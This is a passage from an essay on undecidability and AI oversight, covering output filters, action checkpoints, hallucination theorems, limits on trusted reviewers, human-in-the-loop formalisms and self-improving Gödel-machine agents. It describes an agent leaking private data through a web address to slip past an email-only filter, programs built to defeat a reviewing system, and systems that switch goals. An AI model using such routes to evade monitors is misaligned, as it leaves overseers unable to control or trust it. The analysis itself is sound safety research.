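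A safety requirement can be undecidable even if Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem doesn't cover "never sends a train towards the workers and always responds quickly", because that requirement mentions speed, but the railway example shows that it is undecidable. The proof about `harm` doesn't use Rice's theorem.

### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) define an AI as aligned if all its outputs meet a given standard. They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and conclude that developers should design systems to be aligned from the start rather than try to certify whatever training produces.

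An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always halts. If its inputs have a fixed length, one could in principle test them all. For a prompt of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, however, that would take 2^8000 tests, or about 10^2408. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs:

```
def filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o):
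        return o
    return APPROVED_REPLY
```

If `model` and `judge` always halt and the approved reply passes the judge, every output passes the judge, and nobody has to analyse the model. The remaining difficulty is writing a `judge` that expresses what people want. Existing filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers work similarly, but they learn their standard from examples and come with no proof.

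AI agents call a model repeatedly in a loop, which may run forever even though each call halts. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They stress that halting doesn't make a system aligned, since a harmful system that always halts is just as easy to build, but they claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. It does so only if the inputs also have a limited length. The railway software halts on every signal, but its safety is undecidable because the signals can be arbitrarily long.

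*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, from June 2026, argues that the problem remains for a general AI even if the system is finite. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A verifier may be able to check one finite configuration, though perhaps too slowly to be useful, but it can't certify safety across all finite configurations, including those the system might later turn itself into. The paper concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use.

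Trakhtenbrot's theorem, though, applies only when the structures can be of unlimited size. If developers cap a system's memory, the system has only finitely many configurations, and the theorem no longer applies. The speed of checking is still a serious problem, and it is worst when developers choose to check a system that wasn't designed for it.

The June paper also argues that supervision by a second AI can't help, because any AI able to audit a general AI would itself be general and therefore just as hard to certify, as would its own supervisor. Putting a person at the top wouldn't end this regress, because nobody has certified the person. The claim that the auditor must itself be general is also doubtful, since a small proof checker can confirm a proof written by a far more capable system.

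### Programs that can only propose actions

Another kind of design lets a program compute anything but prevents it from acting directly. Alan McCann of the company Mashin argues for it in *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) and builds a programming language around it in *Intent-Driven Computing*. A program in this language can only issue requests, such as "refund $1,000 to this customer". Separate software checks each request against written rules, then carries it out, refuses it, or suspends it until someone outside the system authorises it.

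No algorithm can determine, for every refund agent, whether it will ever request $1,000. This design doesn't require that prediction, because it is easy to check a request against the $100 limit when it arrives.

The protection depends on the rules. A rule that limits each refund to $100 still lets an agent send the same customer ten refunds of $100. McCann describes an agent that looks up private data, hides it in a web address and leaks it by visiting the page, which a filter that checks only outgoing emails would miss. A single checkpoint would check the web address too, but it would stop the leak only if somebody had written a suitable rule. McCann accepts that deciding whether a policy is right takes human judgment. The checkpoint also governs only actions, so it would not prevent a model from giving someone dangerous advice.

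### Safe programs that a rulebook cannot approve

In November 2026, Pérez-Acle proved that approval rules must leave gaps. A gatekeeper has a rulebook and approves a program only on the basis of a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check against the rulebook. The rulebook is sound, so it never certifies a program that performs the forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe. Now consider this program:

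```
for c in all_certificates():
    if rulebook_accepts(own_text, c):
        open_safe()
```

If the rulebook accepted a certificate for this program, the program would open the safe, making the rulebook unsound. A sound rulebook therefore accepts none, and the program searches forever without doing any harm. The program is safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it. It also isn't much longer than the rulebook. When Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, each needed fewer than 950 characters beyond the certifier's own code.

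To see that the program is safe, a person has to know that the rulebook is sound, and anyone who knows this can add the program to the approved list. Being able to see that the program is safe is therefore not in itself a reason to employ human reviewers. The new rulebook will fail to approve another safe program, and the same steps can be repeated, as they can in Lucas's argument with Gödel sentences.

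Confidentiality is harder to check than safety. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. No rulebook can certify all the programs that comply, because two reports that agree so far may differ later. Nor can any rulebook certify all the programs that don't comply, because a report that has fallen behind the other may catch up. In Pérez-Acle's experiment with random programs, longer tests caught all the known leaks. But they kept rejecting up to 0.37% of compliant programs of a given length, because these programs published the same endless report at different speeds depending on the secret.

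Pérez-Acle also shows which requirements avoid the problem. Evidence can confirm every compliant program only if a finite record of visible behaviour can permanently settle compliance. The requirement "publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but "never opens the safe" does not. People who write rules can use this distinction, although a signed statement may be false and is a poor substitute for good behaviour.

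A gatekeeper doesn't need a perfect rulebook, only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Such a list is easy to write if the only programs the gatekeeper must admit are those of one simple standard form.

### Whether undecidability supports human review

Human reviewers face the same limit as machines unless human insight goes beyond computation, and Lucas and Penrose failed to show that it does. A large neural network is also much harder to read than the short programs in these proofs.

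Human reviewers may still be worth having because of the mistakes they catch. Suppose an automatic checker misses 1% of dangerous systems and a reviewer misses 20% of the ones that get past it. Together they miss 0.2%. A second automatic checker that missed the same 20% would do equally well, and probably faster. The benefit shrinks if the reviewer tends to trust the checker's verdict, or if an attacker has designed the system to fool both. We can learn which arrangement works best from measurements, as with virus detection, but not from undecidability.

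The theorems do support refusing to deploy systems that nobody can analyse. Since no checker can give a correct verdict on every program, a buyer needs a policy for when the checker can't reach one. Treating that result as a "no" gives developers a reason to build systems that are easier to check. This policy is reasonable when a refusal does little harm. It is less useful once the drone has to decide about the convoy, although the army could apply it earlier by not fielding the drone.

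Computability arguments also support distrusting anyone who promises total assurance, as Dougherty teaches computer science students to do. A vendor can still honestly guarantee that a particular system has a stated property, or that a checker never approves a program with a certain kind of flaw. People don't need to be better judges than machines to refuse unanalysed systems or to distrust promises of total assurance, and software can carry out the refusals.

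### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight for reasons other than computability. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

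Article 14 doesn't mention undecidability. Its requirements would make just as much sense if every question about software were decidable, because a system that provably meets its specification can still have the wrong specification or be used in the wrong setting. The article also doesn't assume that people are reliable, since it requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. For systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, legislators generally require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a number they can change.

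## Theorems that an AI system must err or abstain

Article 14 lets overseers override an AI system's output, which would be pointless if the output were always right. Turing's theorem implies that any program asked whether programs halt must sometimes give a wrong answer, abstain or run forever. Two recent groups of results go further, one about language models and questions of every kind, and the other about any AI system that people trust never to be wrong.

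### A world built to contradict the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a program that turns any input text into an output text in finite time. A "formal world" is a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input. The model can learn from any number of correct examples of f. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. Taken literally, this definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless f gives that answer.

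The proof uses a diagonal construction. It numbers the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and numbers all possible questions the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as some text other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as some text other than model 1's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof instead defines the correct answer to question n as some text that differs from the answers of all the models from 0 to n. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later question.

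This works for any list of models that a program can generate, and Xu and colleagues argue that one such list includes every existing language model. They also prove that for any single model, there is a computable f on which it hallucinates.

Suppose three models each correctly say that sharks are not mammals, that the Earth orbits the Sun and that 7 is prime. The construction produces a world in which sharks are mammals, the Earth does not orbit the Sun and 7 is not prime, so all three models hallucinate in that world.

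The theorem shows that such a world exists for any list of models, but not that we live in one. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world because the formal world is part of it. That follows only if the real world includes facts the models cannot reproduce. It does include some, since no program can correctly answer every question about what follows from what in first-order logic, one of their examples. But this has been known since 1936, and it doesn't explain why a chatbot makes up a book title.

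The construction also gives people no advantage. The function f is computable, so a program can find the correct answer to question n by running models 0 to n and returning a text that none of them produced. That program never hallucinates in this world, and a person could find the answers only by doing the same calculation.

### What the paper concludes about human control

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically "without external aids like guardrails, fences, knowledge base, and human control". Guardrails are rules that keep a model's output within limits, and fences are lists of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate with language models. Human control is one of four examples, and software can supply at least the guardrails and the knowledge base. According to the paper, external aids help because they provide information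 about f beyond the training examples, which makes the theorem about single models "inapplicable". A database can provide this information, as can a person.

Xu and colleagues call the human role "paramount" because, they argue, human values are more complex than correctness, and safety-critical decisions usually need empathy and ethical judgment, which may be impossible to compute. They may be right, but their proof does not involve values.

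Another paper, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), blurs this distinction by presenting the theorem as reinforcing the "indispensable role" of direct human intervention and of external aids, such as systems that look up documents. At most, the theorem supports the need for some outside source of information.

### Errors can be rare

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) first strengthens the theorem by proving that there is a single set of acceptable answers on which every possible language model fails infinitely often. These answers can't be computable, since a program that computed them would itself be a language model that never failed.

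Suzuki and colleagues then prove that the probability of a hallucination can still be made as small as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a model that is wrong about every question longer than a million characters makes infinitely many errors, but if only one question in a billion is that long, these errors affect one answer in a billion. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is to blame.

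The guarantee also has limited practical value. It makes no assumptions about how the answers to different questions are related, so the training data would have to cover almost every question people are likely to ask. Real models can manage with less data because many facts follow patterns, but arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, remain a problem.

### Models that say "I don't know"

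Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examine such arbitrary facts and conclude that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". A base model is trained only to imitate a large collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, one should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because many facts seen only once are a sign that many others are missing altogether. This method of estimating what a sample has missed comes from Turing, but it doesn't involve computability.

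The bound applies to models whose probabilities match those of the training text. Further training can change the model's probabilities, for instance by teaching it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could use a database and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates. It would give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and answer "I don't know" to any question it wasn't built to answer.

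Xu and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The calculator answers sums that nobody has given it before, so it would hallucinate in a world where 3 + 8 is not 11, but users don't need it to be correct in that world.

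Some of the disagreement is about what "hallucination" means. *Innovation* (2026) builds on a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a statement is a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper uses the more familiar meaning, a plausible falsehood.

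Models often guess when they could abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it would gain half a point on average, while one that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would lose it a point on average.

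### How often current models err and abstain

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, and abstentions count as zero. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, although Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9%.

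The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The figures above imply a rate of more than half for Claude Fable 5.2. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, at 4.2%. It must therefore get less than 2.5% of all the questions wrong, but it leaves between a fifth and just over half of them without a full answer. A model's error rate thus depends partly on a choice about how often it should abstain.

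Such rates also depend on the details of the test. Fortune (2026) found that early versions of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while the version a few hours later gave 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate.

Models also make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their success rates fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The top scorer was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

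People were right 90.8% of the time on one version from each group. The comparison with the models is rough, because the researchers picked questions that some earlier models got wrong and dropped those that fewer than three in four people solved. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a human checker to be free of error.

Counting mugs is a decidable problem, so undecidability can't explain these mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The mistakes also cluster. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it would get all 16 tries right in only 61% of groups, but the top five models averaged 85.8%. A model that gets a question wrong is therefore fairly likely to get it wrong again, which is a reason to check its answer with a different system.

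### A program that a trusted system cannot approve

The second group of results concerns systems that never make mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, posted their paper in September 2025 and published it in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing. They consider systems that may answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

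- A system is accurate if it is sound, however often it abstains.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on a mistake.
- A system is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Let `A` be a system that examines programs and answers "well-behaved" if a program stops on every input, "not well-behaved" if it doesn't, or "don't know". In its simplest form, Panigrahy and Sharan's counterexample, which they call the Gödel program, looks like this:

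```
def goedel_program():
    if A(own_text) == "well-behaved":
        while True:
            pass
    else:
        return 0
```

Assume for now that `A` always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The proof then takes three steps.

1. If `A` called the program well-behaved, the program would loop forever and `A` would be wrong. An accurate `A` therefore never gives this answer.
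2. The program then returns 0 and stops, so it is well-behaved.
3. The answer "not well-behaved" would be false too, so `A` has to say "don't know".

Anyone who trusts `A` can follow these steps and conclude that the program stops. This is a short proof of something `A` can never output, so `A` is not human-level.

The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or answer at random. Its program takes two inputs, a program P and a record T of a run of `A` on P. If T is a valid record that ends with `A` labeling P well-behaved, the program runs P on (P, T) and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise it returns 0. Checking a finished record always finishes, even if running `A` might not. Suppose there were a valid record of `A` labeling this program well-behaved. Given its own text and that record, the program would have to return a result different from the one it returns, which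 is impossible.

### Planning, graphs and calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, the task of finding a series of moves from a starting position to a goal. They treat each snapshot of a running program as a position, each step as a move, and stopping as the goal. Every accurate, trusted and deterministic system must answer "don't know" on some planning problem, even though a person who trusts the system has a short proof that no plan works.

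Graph reachability is the problem of whether a route connects two points in a network. The networks here are finite, so the problem is decidable and the limit is on speed. For any size T, there is a network on which such a system must run for almost T steps before it can answer, even though a short proof shows there is no route. The theorems also cover semantic properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that consulting the system is not itself harmful.

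Allowing some error doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a system says "halts" with probability p and is calibrated, meaning that a program's actual chance of halting is always within 0.25 of p. Panigrahy and Sharan's program runs the system repeatedly until it determines whether p is above or below one half, then loops forever if p is above and halts if p is below. A calibrated system that always finishes can never answer "halts" for this program, even though the program halts with probability at least 99%.

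### How the claim differs from Penrose's

Penrose's argument requires people to know that their own reasoning is sound, while Panigrahy and Sharan's requires them only to assume that another reasoner is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that an accurate and trusted system cannot solve some problems that people can. They don't claim that people can outdo every AI system or that human reasoning is free of error.

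The person's only advantage is the premise that `A` is accurate. `A` may be able to prove that the Gödel program stops if `A` is accurate, just as Putnam's machine could prove the corresponding statement about its own consistency. But `A` lacks the premise itself, and if it used that premise to call the program well-behaved, it would be wrong. The person's conclusion is no more reliable than their trust in `A`'s accuracy. If `A` is inaccurate and does call the program well-behaved, the program loops, and the person's conclusion that it stops is false.

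### Replacing the human with a second machine

Nothing in the proof depends on the trusting party being human. The following program trusts `A` too:

```
def B(p):
    if p == GOEDEL_PROGRAM_OF_A:
        return "well-behaved"
    return A(p)
```

If `A` is accurate, so is `B`, and `B` gives a correct answer where `A` has to abstain. `B` is cruder than a person because it recognises a single program by its text, but a more capable system could assume that `A` is accurate and work through the three steps itself. The proof that `A` falls short of a human who assumes it is accurate therefore also shows that `A` falls short of a machine that relies on the same assumption.

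Panigrahy and Sharan consider improving the system in this way and reply that the improved system has its own Gödel program. That is true, but a third machine can settle that program, and a script can produce the whole series of machines, as it can for compilers, so the theorem doesn't require a person at any stage.

The definitions also give an odd result when applied to a human. Suppose a program sends a mathematician called Maria its own text, asks whether it will stop, and waits an hour. It loops forever if she replies yes, and stops if she gives any other reply or none. If Maria never makes a false claim, she can't reply yes, so the program stops. A colleague who trusts her can prove in advance that it will. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Maria is not a human-level reasoner, and neither is any other person who is accurate and trusted. Strictly, the theorem covers only systems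 that are programs, but the argument doesn't depend on how Maria arrives at her reply. Whiteley's sentence about Lucas put him in the same position.

Neither people nor current AI systems are accurate in the sense the theorem requires, as the results on easy questions show. An AI system that gave one wrong answer in a million could match people on every problem without contradicting the theorem.

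### How often the problem arises

A Gödel program has to query the system that is judging it about its own behavior, then do the opposite of what the system predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that calls of this kind may not be implausible once systems have general-purpose abilities. Many programs now call AI models, and AI models review many programs, so a model may well review a program that calls it. But such a call causes trouble only if the model's verdict on whether the program stops affects whether it does. Panigrahy and Sharan give no example from existing software.

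Someone who wanted to defeat a reviewing system could easily write such a program. But the program would do nothing useful, so a gatekeeper would lose little by refusing it, and hiring a person to confirm that it returns 0 would hardly be worth the money.

The theorems still establish a limit on any single system. If the system is accurate, there are true answers that it cannot give but an outsider who trusts it can. An outside view therefore always adds something, though it can come from another machine.

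Including a human in the system doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a company's review procedure combines several AI systems with a human reviewer who has the final say. A program could submit itself to this procedure, run forever if the procedure declared that it would stop, and otherwise stop. If the procedure never makes a false claim, it can't declare that the program will stop, even if the human reviewer makes the final decision. The reviewer is part of the system that has to abstain, and only someone or something outside the procedure can give the answer.

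## Whether a system needs a human to supply its goals and standards

Some people who use computability arguments accept that machines may eventually do everything better than people, including checking other machines. They argue that someone outside a system must still decide what the system is for and what counts as doing it well, and that this must be a human. Turing's later work supports the claim that a system needs something from outside, but whether a person has to supply it is a separate question.

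### Turing's ordinal logics

Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) introduced the method that Penrose and Feferman discussed, in which a system's consistency is repeatedly added as a new axiom. Adding "L is consistent" to a system L gives a stronger system L₁, adding "L₁ is consistent" gives L₂, and so on. Pooling the axioms of all these systems gives a system L_ω, and the process continues by adding "L_ω is consistent". Ordinals are numbers that count such stages past infinity, so Turing called the result an ordinal logic.

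A program can write down each new axiom. But a system with infinitely many axioms needs a program to list them, and different programs can list the same axioms. Turing proved that for any true statement of the form "this program never stops", some choice of listing program makes the statement provable at the first stage after L_ω.

This does not provide a way around incompleteness, because the proof relies on a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* explains that the trick works even with the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. Suppose a program lists those axioms while searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the ordinary axioms. Suppose we then add an axiom stating that the listed system is consistent. This axiom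 implies Goldbach's conjecture, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list and make the system inconsistent. But to know that the consistency axiom is true, one must already know that the conjecture is true.

Feferman showed in 1962 that a principle stronger than consistency makes every true statement of arithmetic provable at some stage. The same circularity remains, because recognising the right stage is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true. In *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, Welch calls Turing's results equivocal and suggests they may have disappointed Turing.

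Turing used "ingenuity" for the work that rules can govern and "intuition" for recognising a valid way to continue. No algorithm can always tell valid continuations from invalid ones, but it doesn't follow that people can. A mathematician who doesn't know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true can't tell whether the list in the example is safe.

### Oracles and operators

In the same paper Turing described the oracle machine, an ordinary machine that can query an outside source and use the answers. An oracle for the halting problem, for example, answers every halting question correctly and at once. According to *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017), Turing insisted that the oracle is not a machine. It isn't a person either, because, as Calculemus' *Alan Turing* points out, no human being could do what it does. *Alan Turing* adds that oracle machines are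 incomplete too. The five-line program that defeats any halting predictor also works against machines with an oracle, so none of them can decide which machines with the same oracle halt.

Turing also described choice machines, which pause at certain points until an outside operator chooses how to continue. Someone who sets a system's goals resembles this operator more than an oracle. An oracle is useful because its answers are correct, but a choice machine follows whatever the operator picks, so the choice doesn't have to be correct.

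Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use oracle machines to classify arrangements for human oversight. The human takes the place of the oracle, but they don't assume that the human's answers are correct. They count a question to the human as real only if the answer can affect what the system may output, apart from stopping it. This gives three main arrangements:

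- In trivial monitoring, the system asks no real questions, and the human can only stop it.
- In an endpoint action, the system asks one real question at the end and outputs the answer.
- In an involved interaction, the system asks more than one real question, possibly without any limit fixed in advance.

A route planner, for instance, can show a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout. The method matters in practice even when the available choices are the same. A driver can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but a single list covering every combination of answers would have more than a million entries.

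Chiodo and colleagues classify the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as trivial monitoring. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver rather than on Uber. Chiodo and colleagues favour arrangements with more human involvement, which give people more influence and make the result easier to explain. These arrangements also make it harder to work out whose decision caused a failure.

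This classification helps expose oversight that exists only on paper. It doesn't show that a system needs a human, because the definitions work just as well if a second program answers the questions.

### Two runs with the same record

Chiodo and colleagues start with a human already in the loop. In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (October 2026), Junjie Li and colleagues tried to establish when a system needs any outside input. An anchor is any point where outside information or judgment enters a system.

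In one of their examples, a coding agent must update a particular online service, which it can reach only through an alias. Suppose the alias leads to the right service in one run and to a different service in another, and the agent receives exactly the same responses in both. The two runs then leave identical records, although the agent has done its job in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record would not help.

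The proof doesn't depend on computability, since it applies equally to a monitor with a halting oracle and to a person who reads only the record. The monitor needs information that distinguishes the two cases, such as an authenticated identity for the service, and software can obtain that. Li and colleagues also accept that somebody has to establish whether such pairs of runs can occur in each system in use.

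Their second result does use the halting problem, in much the same way as the proof about the refund limit. They construct a system that pursues its assigned goal while simulating an arbitrary program, and switches permanently to another goal if the program stops. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether it will always keep its original goal.

Li and colleagues infer that oversight must include checks while a system is running. Such checks are often sensible, but the theorem doesn't require them for every system, since developers can sometimes prove that a particular program will always keep to its goal.

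### How far apart the checks can be

Li and colleagues also calculate how long a system can run between checks. Suppose that an agent works in units, such as one round of editing and testing code. Each unit is correct with probability at least p, given that all the earlier ones were correct. The probability that L units in a row are all correct is then at least p^L. If somebody requires this to be at least τ (the Greek letter tau), the longest permissible stretch is

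L* = floor(ln τ / ln p),

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. For p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the fraction is about 13.5, so L* is 13. Thirteen units are all correct with probability at least 0.513, but for fourteen the guarantee drops to 0.488.

A stricter target of τ = 0.9 would reduce L* to 2, while better agents would raise it. With τ back at 0.5, L* is 68 for p = 0.99 and 692 for p = 0.999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The formula therefore justifies fewer and fewer checks as AI improves.

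L* also doesn't depend on whether the checks work, so Li and colleagues introduce q, the probability that a check finds and corrects an error. If q is 0.99 and a 100-unit task is checked at least every 13 units, the chance that any of the eight checks leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%.

The checker can be a person or a program, and a person isn't always the better choice. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

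### The premise that brings in the human

Li and colleagues allow people to automate routine checks after validating them. For tasks such as proof checking, they would require almost no outside input while the system runs, because people can review the specification and the checker in advance. But they call human judgment ineliminable in authorising and revising the purposes and standards that a system follows.

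The argument that a system needs a human to supply its goals and standards explicitly covers only AI systems that serve human purposes. It also defines the goal as the standard set by an authorised person or institution. The human role follows almost immediately from this premise and definition, so Gödel's and Turing's results aren't needed. Without the premise and definition, the mathematics shows only that some judgments need information from outside the record.

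Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example that separates the two issues. A person privately chooses 0 or 1, and a system has to output the same number. If nothing else the system can observe depends on the choice, no system, however powerful, can be certain of getting it right without hearing from that person. A single message is enough, though, and the system can then run forever without further help. If another source reveals the choice, the system doesn't need to hear from the person at all. Human input is therefore necessary when a human is the only source of the information the system needs. Lu stresses that the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't imply that a human is ever the only source.

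### Gödel machines and Löb's theorem

Self-improving AI systems are a good test of the idea that a system can't establish its own reliability, because they have to evaluate their own replacements. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one such system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It starts with a goal and axioms describing its hardware, its software and what it knows about its environment. It then searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of its software would serve the goal better than continuing to search, and makes the change only if it finds one. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

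In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber shows that every such rewrite is the best available choice, within Gödel's limits on what is provable. The user still supplies the machine's goal, which Schmidhuber's overview of AI, *2006* (2007), describes as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", a formula that assigns a value to each outcome.

In 1955, Martin Löb proved a theorem that makes it difficult for a machine that relies on proofs to approve a successor that also relies on them. Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic, and let S be any statement. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. The proof uses a sentence C that amounts to "if T proves C, then S is true".

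1. If T proves C, then T can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with C itself, T proves S. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves C, then T proves S".
2. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Together these give "if T proves C, then S is true", which is C.
3. T has therefore proved C, and by step 1 it proves S.

Suppose that a machine acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and that it can build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking each action, the machine would have to prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to settle every decision in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a successor make them.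 The machine may be able to approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but then each generation would use a weaker system than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

A machine may be able to reduce the problem by proving directly that a particular successor behaves safely, without relying on the successor's own proofs. Somebody can also add the axiom that T is sound, much as Breitner's proof checker for Lean assumes set theory, but the enlarged system then has the same problem.

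People don't seem to be any better than machines at proving that their own reasoning is sound. Chalmers argued against Penrose that any reasoner, human or machine, that is certain of its own consistency ends up contradicting itself. People trust their students and their own future judgment based on experience, without a proof that either is sound, and they are sometimes wrong. A person who vouches for a machine relies on the same kind of evidence, which a machine can also use.

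### Testing instead of proving

Recent self-improving systems rely on this kind of evidence. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped Schmidhuber's demand for proofs because, for most changes to an AI system, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. Their system is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, but not the language model it is built around, and then attempts a set of programming tasks. Each new version that can still edit code goes into an archive, from which the system picks the next versions to modify.

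In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the agent compare several past attempts, including those by other versions of itself, before each change. They tested their system against the earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses versions to modify by how well their descendants have done. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved. SWE-bench tasks involve repairing existing software, and Polyglot tasks cover several programming languages.

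| System | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

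The Darwin results came from older language models and different sets of tasks, so only the Huxley and Mendel results are directly comparable with each other. The Darwin experiment on SWE-bench ran for 80 rounds over about two weeks. Two ancestors of its best version scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

These systems improved without proving anything about themselves, but a higher score can be misleading. If 100 versions all had a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the luckiest would typically solve about 66% of them. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a gain on test data doesn't justify a change if the range of versions a system can reach is too large for the amount of data. Liu and colleagues also found that an improvement may not carry over to other tasks. The Huxley-Gödel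 Machine's starting agent solved 16.7% of tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but the agent it developed on Polyglot solved 13.3%. The Mendel agent solved 26.7%.

Better statistics can reduce these risks. The method in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lets the user limit the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. With a limit of 5%, for example, the system could allow a 2.5% risk on the first change, 1.25% on the second, and so on. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation that is hidden from it.

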